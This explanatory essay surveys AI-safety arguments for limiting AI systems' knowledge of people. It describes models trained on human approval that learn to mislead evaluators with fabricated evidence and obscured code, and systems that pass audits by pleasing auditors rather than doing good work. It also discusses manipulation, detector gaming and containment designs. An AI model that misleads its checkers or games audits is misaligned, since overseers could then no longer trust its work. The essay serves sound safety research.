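# Limiting what AI systems learn about people through the choice of training data and environments

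## What a human model is and how training could produce one

In AI safety research, a human model is knowledge that lets an AI system predict what people believe, want, approve of or do. Today's large language models have a great deal of this knowledge because developers train them on text that people wrote. A chess program that learned only by playing against copies of itself has almost none. Researchers disagree about whether such knowledge makes an advanced system more dangerous, and about whether anyone could build a very capable system without it.

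The case for leaving human models out of AI dates from early 2019, when Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant suggested in *Thoughts on Human Models* that advanced AI might be safer without them and called for more work on building it that way. They thought an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment, which an algorithm builds from rules and random numbers, was "significantly less likely to develop human models" than one trained on human text and video. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Garrabrant was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI.

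The suggestion assumes that the choice of training data decides whether a human model forms, an empirical claim that could be false. It also leaves open how much ability a system loses when its developers keep information about people out of its training, and whether the resulting system would be safer.

Kumar and Garrabrant introduce the term "human model" for models that designers build on purpose, such as a network that predicts whether a person would say yes or no to a described outcome. But they also worry about AI that develops human models "by default", so the term must also cover knowledge of people that an AI acquires without anyone intending it.

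### Learning by prediction and learning by reward

A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure that changes them little by little. A language model is trained to predict text. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability, written p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller. It then repeats this with the next stretch of text. Developers don't have to supply any information about who wrote the text or what the writers think.

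Knowing about the authors still lowers the penalty. Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) shows this with a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of imaginary author. A-types believe one set of statements (set A), B-types believe another (set B), and O-types believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is a series of statements by one unnamed author. Suppose that the two sets are the same size and do not overlap, and that an article opens with three statements from set A. A B-type cannot have written it. An A-type always opens this way and an O-type does so one time in eight, so the odds are eight to one that the author is an A-type, and the next statement will come from set A with a probability of 17/18, about 94%. A predictor that used only the overall frequency of statements in the encyclopedia would put this probability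 at 50% and receive a higher penalty on average.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles. A probe, a simple classifier fit to a network's internal activity, could then identify the author's type with 98% accuracy from the activity at the fifth token. The network also used this information to generate text. When Andreas set its starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time.

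Real authors hold beliefs that no list of statements could capture, but the same pressure acts on a network that predicts their words. Andreas recounts a 2017 experiment in which Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, although the training did not target this, and it separated positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. Forcing that unit to its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or hostile reviews. Predicting video should reward the same kind of knowledge, since what happens next in a film of a kitchen depends largely on what the cook wants.

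In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the network, usually called an agent, receives an observation from its environment, picks an action, and from time to time gets a numerical reward. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely, so the agent learns whatever raises its reward. In a maze, it learns about walls and keys. If the reward comes from people who rate its answers, it learns what those people approve of. In self-play, the agent masters a game by playing copies of itself, without records of human play, so it has to anticipate an opponent that is not a person.

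Developers of leading systems combine these methods. They first train a system on a large human-generated corpus and then refine it through post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning and accounts for a growing share of the gains in ability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A system's training distribution is all the data, tasks and situations it learns from, and how often each occurs. This includes the raters as well as the web pages, so a developer who cleaned up only the corpus would change only part of the distribution.

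### Agents, people in general and particular people

"Knowledge about people" includes different kinds of knowledge that a training distribution can supply separately. The most general is an agent model, which lets a system predict another goal-directed thing, human or not. Philosophers often describe agents in terms of beliefs about the world, desires about how it should be, and intentions that follow from the two. Andreas uses this scheme to describe authors, but it fits a fox or a chess program about as well. A system can acquire an agent model from self-play without learning that people sleep, lie or dislike queuing.

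Knowledge of people in general fills that gap. It includes common wants and fears, the limits of human memory and attention, typical mistakes, and differences between groups. Knowledge of particular people goes further, to a given user's opinions or the habits of the engineer who oversees the system. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) separates the two by giving language models either a person's demographic details or some of that person's opinions, then asking them to predict an opinion they have not seen. Which input helped more depended on the subject. For sports and entertainment, demographics added little while prior opinions helped, as one would expect where tastes are idiosyncratic.

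Theory of mind, the ability to track what another agent believes, wants or intends, can draw on any of this knowledge. Tests of it usually check whether a system can predict how someone will act on a belief that the system has reason to think is false. In one of Andreas's examples, a character named Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When Pat was a physicist, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 completed the story with the correct physics. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat expect the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect.

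*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) made it much clearer how much current systems have learned about particular people. It tested whether models could name the author of a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer behind 55% of some 15,000 anonymous peer reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference, none of which had ever been public. On new Reddit comments, its accuracy rose with how much the author had posted in the forum over the past year, from 2% for users with no posts there to 69% for those with more than 500.

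That gradient is good but indirect evidence that frequency in the training data matters, because outsiders cannot inspect the data and Desai and colleagues had to rely on proxies for exposure. Recognising a style is also different from predicting a person, so the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, write comments in the manner of Reddit users, given only a username and a forum. The model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the intended user for 74 of the 166 accounts that it had both called familiar and identified from real comments, and for none of the 149 accounts that were neither familiar nor identified. The same model wrote and judged the imitations, so a human reader might have been harder to convince.

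### What a corpus and a generated world show the learner

Video games used procedural generation before AI researchers did. *Rogue* (1980) built a new dungeon every time someone played, and *Elite* (1984) fitted thousands of planets into 64 kilobytes of memory by recreating each star system from a stored random seed whenever the player arrived. *Increasing Generality in Machine Learning through Procedural Content Generation* (2019) traces how machine-learning researchers adopted the technique to reduce overfitting, in which an agent learns the quirks of its training levels and fails on new ones. In OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a set of 16 small generated games, agents needed to train on 500 to 1,000 different levels before they could cope with new ones, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 to do as well on new levels as on the training levels. They mostly learned to recognise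 objects and steer.

| The learner can find out about | From a corpus of human text and video | From a procedurally generated world |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in general | Authors, characters and players pursuing goals on almost every page | Only such agents as the designers include: scripted enemies, or copies of the learner |
| People in general | What people want, fear, pay for and get wrong; how they argue and what persuades them | Nothing directly, though the rules, artwork and scoring carry traces of their makers |
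| Particular people | The opinions and style of anyone who published enough | Nothing, unless records of human play or human ratings enter the training |

The traces in the right-hand column are faint but real. For example, human artists drew the objects in OpenAI's generated games, and a person decided that collecting coins should count as success.

A system's task may also matter more than its data. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is an edited transcript of a debate between Garrabrant and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. Shah preferred to think of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10 instead of a yes-or-no property. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mainly on what its developers want it to do, and secondarily on the source of its feedback. A system for physics could stay low on the scale, unlike a system for marketing.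 During the conversation, Shah came to accept that even in physics, feedback on how a system reasons would bring in considerably more information about people than feedback on its results alone. His view is compatible with the 2019 suggestion, since tasks are part of the training distribution. But it implies that replacing the corpus with a generated world would achieve little if the developers then trained the system for marketing.

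### Having a human model and using it to manipulate

A system could have an excellent human model without manipulating anyone. To manipulate someone, it would also have to choose its outputs for their effect on that person, and produce that effect by exploiting the person's mistakes or weaknesses. A doctor, for example, may know as well as a confidence trickster which symptoms frighten people, but not use that knowledge to manipulate patients.

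Networks can hold information about a person that has no influence on their output. The experiments in *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the name at the end of a message and the gendered style of its wording. Probes could read the gender of the name from the network's activity with at most 72% accuracy, and changing the name had no effect on the replies. Probes read the gendered style almost perfectly, and changing it did affect the replies.

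Kumar and Garrabrant accept the distinction between modelling people and manipulating them, but are not much reassured by it. They write that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", meaning that a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them. Whether they are right is a question about safety, separate from the question of how much a system knows about people, which can be stated mathematically.

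### Mutual information as a first measure

Kumar and Garrabrant state part of their case in terms of mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let H be some fact about people and M the state of the AI system. Then

I(M;H) = H(H) − H(H|M)

The notation confusingly uses H for two things. The H outside the brackets is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a fact with several possible values, entropy is −Σ p log₂ p bits, where p runs over the probabilities of those values. H(H) is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the system, and H(H|M) is the average uncertainty left afterwards.

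For example, a certain resident may or may not want a tram line on her street. With no other information, yes and no are equally likely, so H(H) is exactly 1 bit. If someone can read the system's state, and whichever answer it indicates is right nine times in ten, the remaining uncertainty is −(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The mutual information is then 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A state that was right only half the time would carry 0 bits, and one that was always right would carry the full bit.

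*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a similar before-and-after comparison, measured in years instead of bits. The task was to estimate the ages of 300 authors with synthetic profiles. Guessing the median age gave an average error of 11.3 years. A predictor that saw less than 0.2% of a language model's internal state, and none of the authors' text, cut the error to 6.6 years. However, having information in its internal state doesn't guarantee that a model will answer correctly. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models misjudged authors' ages and were poorly calibrated about it.

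Such readings are easy to over-interpret. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's internal activity with 94–98% accuracy. A crude classifier that counted short strings in the conversation text reached 92–98%. The users were role-played and the scripts revealed their attributes, so the probes could not show whether the chatbot had inferred anything about them.

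The measure gives a bit about someone's shoe size the same weight as a bit about what would deceive that person. It also fails to count knowledge of traits that all humans share. If every resident hates waiting two hours for a tram, then H(H) is zero for that preference and so is the mutual information, even for a system that predicts the hatred perfectly. Counting such knowledge would require a probability distribution over the ways human beings might have turned out, and nobody knows how to write that distribution down.

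Still, the measure does set an upper limit on what a system can learn about people from its data. If everything that M contains about H arrived through some data D, then I(M;H) cannot be larger than I(D;H), because processing data cannot add information that the data lacked. A system could not learn about actual people from a world that contained no trace of them, however capable it was. But D has to include whatever the system reads once it is in use, including users' messages. Kumar and Garrabrant also concede that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever set them, so in practice a generated world would lower the limit without bringing it to zero. The inequality also sets no minimum on what a system learns. A corpus full of information about people makes a human model possible, but only experiments can show how much of one a given system forms.

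## Arguments that an AI is safer if it knows less about people

Kumar and Garrabrant gave four reasons to think that an AI's knowledge of people is dangerous. It could help the AI get bad work past the people who check it, and it could make the consequences of a programming error worse. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer. Trying to predict people might also produce unwanted goal-directed parts inside the system. They did not present these reasons as decisive, and by 2021 Garrabrant thought they had left out the strongest one, which concerns what overseers can see inside a system.

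### Audits that a system has learned to pass

In their main example, developers have built an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and want it to design a mass transit system for a new city. They think it is safe but are not certain, so they first run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, using data about an invented city and then about stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. The developers must then decide whether to enter the real city's data and build the resulting design.

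Kumar and Garrabrant would be more willing to say yes if the system had no human model. They distinguish what people actually want, on reflection, from the procedures people use to evaluate it, such as approving what looks good after a limited time. The developers' audit is one of these procedures. A system that knows about transport but not about auditors will pass mostly by producing good designs, whereas one that also knows what auditors approve of can pass with designs that merely look good, and will tend to do so if those are easier to find. The post compares this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past tests instead of the material. The higher that student's score, the less it shows about how well they know the subject.

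Passing an audit can become much weaker evidence of quality if the AI system learns what auditors like. Suppose that one design in ten is good, and that the audit passes 90% of good designs and 5% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, 90 good ones and 45 bad ones pass, so a design that passes has a 67% chance of being good. Now suppose that the system has learned what auditors like, and that half of its bad designs pass. Then 450 bad designs pass along with the 90 good ones, and the chance that a passing design is good falls to 17%, even though the auditors are as careful as before and the designs are no worse on average.

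A system that understands passengers might make up for the loss by producing good designs more often, since it would know how far people are willing to walk to a station. If its bad designs still passed the audit half the time, 53% of its designs would have to be good for a design that passed to again have a 67% chance of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant also assume that the audit relies on human judgement. Developers who could measure part of what they want directly, for example by simulating journey times, would depend less on the auditors' impressions.

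*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) later tested how often wrong work gets past real people. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then train a language model to score well with it. In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and people had three minutes to judge whether the choice was right. In the other, the model wrote programs, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to test each one.

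Training raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers about the passages from 41.0% to 65.1% when the reward model came from ratings of similar answers, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it came from chatbot users' general preferences. For wrong programs, the rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Correctness barely improved in all three cases. Reduced effort does not explain the rise for programs, since checkers spent slightly longer on those from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them. But that model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code with fewer of the errors people look for first. In the reading task, training made the fabricated evidence more convincing.

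This is good evidence that training a model for approval makes approval a less reliable check, but weaker evidence that AI should know less about people. The models had read the same human text before and after the extra training, so Wen and colleagues varied the reward and not the background knowledge. For the programs, the reward did not come from human ratings. A pilot study had shown that people check programs with a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A model could learn to do that without representing a person at all. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models misled people far less often. Where correctness can be measured automatically, developers might therefore protect their audits by changing the reward without changing the training corpus.

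Ignorance of people could also make an audit harder. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute discuss AI agents that carry out safety research for people to review. They share the 2019 worry, expecting training on human approval to leave behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. But they also expect "alien mistakes", which reviewers may miss because they don't resemble human errors, even when they are easy to correct. For example, an agent might name the file for a secret test of scheming "scheming_test", which would reveal its purpose to the model under test.

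The agents Bowkis and colleagues have in mind learned from human text. A system trained without it would presumably make stranger mistakes. If auditors therefore passed 20% of its bad transit designs instead of 5%, a design that passed would have a 33% chance of being good. That is still better than the 17% for the system that knows its auditors, but these rates are invented too, and under other guesses the system that knows its auditors could do better.

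### Debugging as a way of selecting for hidden flaws

Keeping human models out of an AI system would not fully protect the audit. If developers repeatedly reject flawed designs, adjust the system and audit it again, they select for versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge this effect, which they call outer-loop optimisation. They think it is weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its auditors, because such a system can search for a pleasing design every time it works on a problem, while developers audit and debug much less often.

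Some ways of trying again after an AI fails a safety test may do no harm. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, imagines developers whose training methods produce a misaligned AI, one with aims they did not intend, 90% of the time. They have a test that 90% of aligned AIs pass and 90% of misaligned AIs fail. If they use the test in training, a misaligned AI needs only a small change to pass, so an AI that passes probably still has only about a 10% chance of being aligned. If they instead keep the test out of training, discard every AI that fails and start again with another method, an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

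MacDermott illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers in the street to translate a sentence, and the first person who can does speak French. Bob puts the sentence on a poster and promises the money to whoever says it in French at the next corner, so the first passer-by looks up the translation.

By this reasoning, developers who discarded each rejected transit design and drew a fresh one could keep their 67% however many designs they went through. Debugging is different, because the developers fix what the auditors noticed. In the invented example, 855 of the 900 bad designs fail the first audit. If repairs merely hid the flaw in a tenth of these, about 85 more bad designs would pass the next audit, and the share of good designs among those that had passed would fall from 67% to 41%. (This ignores any designs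 that the repairs really improve.)

The two uses of a test are not fully distinct. MacDermott concedes that developers normally use earlier results to choose what to try next. A commenter added that attempts are unlikely to be independent, because most of the developers' ideas could fail together if alignment is hard. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that ordinary training objectives already contain many measures that correlate with alignment, and argues that it is better to train on some of these and hold others back. Kumar and Garrabrant are probably right that the pressure from debugging is weaker, but how much weaker depends on what developers do after a failed audit.

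### Bugs that misuse knowledge of people

The argument from bugs concerns an AGI that differs from its intended design because of a coding error or because its makers misunderstood their own theory. Kumar and Garrabrant want every system similar to the intended one to be safe too. They expect an error to change how a system uses its knowledge. An error that makes behaviour depend on human preferences in the wrong way seems to them more dangerous than one that involves only abstract puzzles.

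One such error is to encode values wrongly. If a puzzle-solving system's objective had the wrong sign, the system would seek bad solutions to puzzles. With the same error, a system that had an accurate description of what people value would seek whatever they like least.

Something like this happened on a small scale when OpenAI trained a language model on people's ratings of its text, as described in *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019). In a passage quoted in *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, OpenAI reports that a code change accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of a penalty for drifting away from the original model's language. As a result, the model kept writing natural English while training pushed it toward low ratings. OpenAI had told the raters to give very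 low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and discovered the problem when it had finished.

This supports the claim that a wrong sign does more damage when the objective contains information about people, since the ratings identified the worst kind of text. But the model had learned from the corpus how to write explicit text, and the ratings then made such text a target. A developer could have reduced the risk by changing either the corpus or the ratings.

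Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Garrabrant worked, applies similar reasoning in *Hyperexistential separation* (2017) to outcomes that people would consider worse than death. If an AI had a complete description of human values, a single reversed sign in its goals would make it pursue such outcomes. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this to be prevented by adding a decoy, a harmless event that the AI's goals rank as the worst of all so that a reversed AI would pursue it instead. He argues that a capable AI would realise the event was likely to happen only because its own goals mentioned it, and would leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

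Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is to avoid teaching the AI the part of human values that distinguishes death from things worse than death. People who label examples for the AI could mark all of these simply as "bad". The AI could still learn much else about what people want.

Yudkowsky does not apply this reasoning to every error. A calculator that adds 17 and 17 to get 34 is very similar in design to one that gets −34. Engineers prevent the error without trying to make the calculator's design very different from every faulty one. Keeping a distance makes more sense for fates worse than death because they are extremely bad and few designs would lead to them, so designers can realistically stay away from all of those designs.

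Threats depend on much of the same information. Someone who wants a concession from an AI that cares about human values can threaten to bring about the outcomes that are worst by those values. Kumar and Garrabrant treat this as a security failure. One commenter on their post replied that anyone with goals can be threatened, even without a bug, and that an AI with no concern for people might itself threaten people. That AI would at least be worse at making threats if it knew little about people, since an effective threat requires some idea of what the victim fears.

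The last danger from bugs is manipulation, which Kumar and Garrabrant group with hacking and concealment. A faulty system could do all three more easily if it could predict people's mistakes and the loopholes they will overlook. This is hard to dispute, but their claim that modelling people lies close to manipulating them in design space is harder to assess, because they do not define the distance. Another commenter asked whether a police analyst should refuse to build a program that predicts which crimes will go unsolved, on the grounds that it would be too similar to a program that tries to commit the perfect crime. Most people would see no danger in the analyst's program, which would have no goal that a crime could serve and no means of committing one.

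### Minds and agents inside the system

Kumar and Garrabrant take the term "mind crime" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it for the mistreatment of morally relevant beings that exist inside a computation. If some computations can feel pain, an AI that predicts people by simulating them in detail might create beings that suffer and then delete them. The danger would depend on how detailed the simulation was. The author types that Andreas's small network tracked are too simple to raise this concern, but predicting how a particular person would get through a month of bad news might require something much closer to a mind. Leaving people out would not remove the problem entirely, because a generated world full of learning agents might also contain beings that matter morally.

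One argument is that modelling people might produce unexpected agents. People pursue goals, so a system that searches for a good way to predict them may settle on an internal process that also pursues goals, possibly ones the system's developers did not want. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves think human modelling makes this only slightly more likely.

Limiting what a system learns about people may even make it less safe. In the 2021 debate with Shah, Garrabrant granted that a system that cannot learn reasoning from people has to discover it through a search that resembles evolution. Such a search covers a wider range of possible reasoning processes, which makes unwanted agents more of a problem, and the system it produces may be hard for people to understand. Garrabrant expected advanced systems to contain internal optimisers in any case.

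### What overseers can tell apart

In that debate, Garrabrant clarified that modelling people is close to manipulating them in the sense that an overseer who examines the inside of a system will find it hard to tell the two apart. The argument did not depend on the chance that a system that models people will spontaneously start to manipulate them.

Overseers who want to prevent manipulation could let a system think about physics but forbid all thought about people, or they could forbid only manipulative thought. Garrabrant suggested that 20 years of serious work might make the broader ban enforceable, but had no hope for the narrower one.

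To explain a bridge design well to an engineer, an AI has to predict what she already knows and which step will confuse her. It would have to predict the same things to get a dangerous design past her. An overseer who could list every concept active in the system might find the same list in both cases, because the cases differ in how the AI uses its predictions. If the AI were instead supposed to think only about loads and materials, any sign that it was thinking about the engineer would be a reason to stop it.

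One result from Wen and colleagues fits Garrabrant's pessimism about the narrower ban. Earlier researchers had built a probe that was almost perfect at catching flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A modified version did little better than chance on programs from the model trained to pass simple tests, which misled people without anyone intending it to. This was one method applied to a small model, so better tools might succeed. The result also leaves open whether overseers could detect all thought about people. Garg's criticism of probes that read users' attributes may apply to such a detector too, because it may respond to words in the text rather than to anything the system has inferred.

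An audience member pointed out that a system able to think about agents in general might attack whoever was running it without knowing that they were human. Garrabrant considered such thought less dangerous than thought about people, but still dangerous enough to worry about. Shah agreed that a developer who took this approach should probably forbid thought about agents too. Neither knew whether a very powerful system could do without it, and the ban would be unworkable if it could not.

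Shah mainly replied that the task matters more than the source of the feedback. Much of the debate concerned iterated amplification, a method that the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed. In this method, people solve hard problems by breaking them into easier ones with help from AI assistants, and a new AI learns to do what the whole team did. Shah thought this could produce an extremely capable physics system that knew little about people, even though people had trained it.

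Garrabrant answered that the people in this method supply physics but also oversee how the system works, and that their oversight brings in much of what is distinctive about being human. Shah then conceded that process feedback, which judges how a system reasons, brings in more information about people than feedback on results does, unless there is some correct way of judging reasoning that doesn't depend on human nature. Shah guessed, with admittedly made-up numbers, that process feedback would multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% in a system for sales or marketing, which would already have plenty.

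When developers judge only a system's results, it learns less about people, but they may miss dangerous reasoning that happens to produce correct results. Judging the reasoning too teaches the system something about its judges. Shah said that iterated amplification would be pointless without feedback on the reasoning process.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight and so preferred to accept the extra information. Overseers could train a system on cases designed to provoke bad behaviour, look inside it for concepts connected with deception, and check what it would have done in other circumstances. Shah ended up slightly more interested in AI without human models but still would not have put resources into it, partly because of doubts about how useful it would be and how safe it would remain as it grew more capable. Garrabrant thought the two approaches had different kinds of risk, did not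 know which was riskier, and wanted researchers to pursue both.

More recent evidence does not settle this disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues write that misaligned behaviour in current models is often easy to catch, because the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. This favours Shah's view, but they also warn that methods that work on such models may fail on systems more capable than people.

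*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), which Christiano wrote a few months after the debate, applies the idea of withholding information to systems that learn to answer questions. Such a system might learn to predict what a human would say instead of answering honestly, and if the human answers used in training contain mistakes, reproducing them earns a better score. Developers might avoid this by hiding enough about people, or about the training process, that the system cannot easily predict the human answer and has to fall back on the honest one. Christiano had reservations about the approach and raised it as a possibility to examine. Unlike the audit argument, it concerns what a system learns to do before anyone checks its work.

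### How much knowledge would have to go

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that designers should decide early whether to use human modelling and that, to the extent that it is a bad idea, "it is best to not ...". Most of the arguments against human modelling do not require avoiding it entirely.

| Argument | Knowledge that creates the risk | Would removing part of it help? |
|---|---|---|
| Less independent audits | What auditors approve of and what they miss | Yes, but much of the gain may come only when little is left |
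| Wrongly encoded values | What people would consider the worst outcomes | Yes, if that part is missing from the system's goals |
| Threats | What people would consider the worst outcomes, in a system that cares about avoiding them | Yes, for the same reason |
| Manipulation | People's mistakes, and how they react | Yes, by degrees |
| Mind crime | Enough detail to simulate a person | Yes, if the remaining models are too crude to suffer |
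| Unexpected agents | How goal-directed reasoners behave, human or not | Probably only a little |
| Honest answers | Enough to predict what people would say | Yes, once honesty becomes easier to learn than prediction |
| Oversight of thought about people | Anything about people that the system uses in its reasoning | Hardly, unless almost nothing remains |

The audit argument is a partial exception because its benefits are uneven. In the invented transit example, reducing the pass rate of bad designs from 50% to 25% raises the chance that a passed design is good from 17% to only 29%, while reducing it from 10% to 5% raises that chance from 50% to 67%. If the pass rate falls in proportion to what the system knows about auditors, developers who remove half of this knowledge may gain little.

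Removing the wrong knowledge about people could make things worse. An AI that designs transit systems and knows what auditors like, but not what passengers need, would produce fewer good designs and be just as hard to audit. For most of these arguments, developers therefore need to decide which knowledge to remove before deciding how much.

Garrabrant's oversight argument comes closest to requiring that a system have no models of humans at all. Its advantage is that overseers can treat any thought about people as a warning. If the system were allowed to think about people for some purposes, ordinary use would trigger the warning, and overseers would again have to decide which thoughts were benign. The transit system would fail this strict standard, since nobody can design a transport network without considering its riders.

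## Proposed designs, and how knowledge of people could leak into them

Other kinds of system might come closer than a transit planner to having no models of people. Four proposals describe what such a system could learn from, what its developers would have to withhold from it, and what they could use it for.

### Chalmers's virtual worlds

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued that researchers should create the first human-level AI inside a simulated world, where he expected it to evolve. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blog report of an earlier talk, Chalmers thought direct programming "really hard" and learning "still hard", doubted that anyone could extend a software copy of a human brain very far, and considered simulated evolution the most promising approach. The system would learn from its surroundings and from whatever evolved alongside it, while researchers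 watched from outside.

Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity". The singularity is the rapid growth in intelligence that he expected once AI systems began to design better ones. He pointed out that information leaking into the simulated world matters, as well as information leaking out. A very advanced AI that could read human texts would easily learn to model much of human psychology, so he argued that researchers should give it no texts, avoid communicating with it, and remove any design quirks that hint that somebody made its world.

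He did not think anyone could achieve this perfectly. People would have to design the world, so its inhabitants could always infer something about them, and a system far more intelligent than people would probably find clues that the designers had missed. He thought partial ignorance would still give researchers an initial period to study systems at about the human level or somewhat above it, and this is the main use of the design. If the researchers liked what they found, they would allow limited communication and later give the system access to the real world, so it would learn about people at about the time it became useful to them.

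Such a world might also restrict what the system knows about itself. Simulating the detailed physics of a brain would take a lot of computing power, so Chalmers considered a world with simple physics in which the agents' minds run as separate programs. Inhabitants who examined their bodies would find no brains, and he expected them to conclude that mind and body are different kinds of thing.

### Yudkowsky's behaviorist genie

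Yudkowsky's proposal restricts the models that a system may use but does not specify its training data. In *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital (a website with many explanations of AI alignment), a genie is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. A behaviorist genie does this without modelling any mind in more detail than an approved class of models allows. For example, it might predict that a pedestrian will walk around a hole in the pavement, but not work out what would persuade her to sign a contract.

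The ban covers people, other AI systems and distant alien civilisations, and to some extent the genie's own workings. The genie could still understand material objects and technology extremely well, which might be enough for an achievement that changed the world's prospects. In principle it could read human text, as long as it formed no detailed model of the people who wrote it. But training a network to predict text tends to produce such models.

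Arbital describes two ways to build the genie. In one, the AI detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and switches to an approved model. It would need a reliable test of whether a computation amounts to a person, and the test would have to let through enough harmless computations for the AI to function. In the other, the system cannot improve itself, and its developers understand every algorithm in it and give it little capacity for modelling people. Human monitors might also have to approve each new subject it takes up. If the system tried to model people in a new context once a second, the monitors would face 86,400 requests a day.

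The genie's programmers might be an exception, because it needs to understand what they intend. Its model of them could be better than its model of anyone else, though still too crude for manipulation. This would reintroduce the distinction between using knowledge of people to help them and using it to manipulate them, which Garrabrant had no hope of enforcing.

### Hubinger's STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) adapts the approach to ordinary machine learning in a proposal called STEM AI, which would train a network only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which examine what a network is computing, to make sure it computed nothing unrelated to those problems. Hubinger, then at the same institute as Garrabrant, cited the 2019 post for the reasons to avoid human models.

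Hubinger assessed STEM AI, like the other ten proposals, on two aspects of safety and two of practicality. One aspect of safety, outer alignment, is whether people would want a system that perfectly pursued its training objective. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this test, because the best possible problem solver would likely develop goals that put it in conflict with people. STEM AI might still be safe if training could stop such goals from developing in practice.

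That is a matter of inner alignment, which concerns whether training produces a system that pursues the intended objective. Hubinger is unsure what developers should do about it. A network that models only chemistry could still create another model that covers other subjects. He suggests either preventing the network from developing internal optimisers or ensuring that any it develops are myopic, meaning that they choose outputs by a fixed standard rather than by the outputs' consequences. The absence of human models might make both easier, because modelling an agent makes a system more likely to become one. On this account, keeping human models out of a system would support other safety measures but could not replace them.

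Training competitiveness depends on whether a group that is ahead of its rivals could train a system this way without losing its lead. Hubinger thought this would depend on how well machine learning worked on scientific problems compared with language or robotics. In 2020 he could point to progress on theorem proving and protein folding, but he could not predict how far that progress would go.

Hubinger thought one of the largest obstacles was performance competitiveness, meaning whether the finished system could do what people want advanced AI for. A system confined to science could not do most jobs. However, solving problems such as protein folding or nanotechnology might be worth more than anything else an advanced AI could do, and might cure major diseases. STEM AI also could not help researchers align a later system with human values, because that work requires thinking about people.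 None of the other 10 proposals has this limitation. The world could end up with technology that made advanced AI much easier to build, but no better understanding of how to make it safe. Hubinger suggested directing STEM AI towards technologies that might help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain in software, but doubted how well this would work.

### Cannell's simulated societies

Jacob Cannell (2022), in *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, proposes to withhold knowledge of the modern world from AI agents while letting them learn a great deal about minds. The agents would grow up in simulated societies, where they would have to predict one another's emotions, intentions and plans to cooperate and compete. Their worlds would have little technology, and the agents would have no words for computation or simulation. Magic would replace technology as a difficult puzzle that rewards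 the agents who solve it, so researchers could judge how inventive an agent design was without teaching the agents real engineering.

The simplest version would be a text game run by a language model, and later ones might resemble Minecraft or a photorealistic film. All would test whether a given AI design produces altruistic agents. In one scenario, an agent that has acquired great powers can either rule the world permanently or give up its life to revive and empower everyone else. Human judges score the choice, but the agents never learn the score. Cannell also wants to keep the agents from believing in an afterlife that rewards good behaviour. An agent that expected a reward might behave well for that reason alone, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of altruism.

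Cannell expects intelligent systems to converge on similar goals and structures, so he thinks developers would control a system mainly through the information it learns from. Even a powerful design, he writes, is in practice "completely constrained by its training data". Someone with Einstein's gifts who grew up in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become another Plato, and would more likely have become a farmer.

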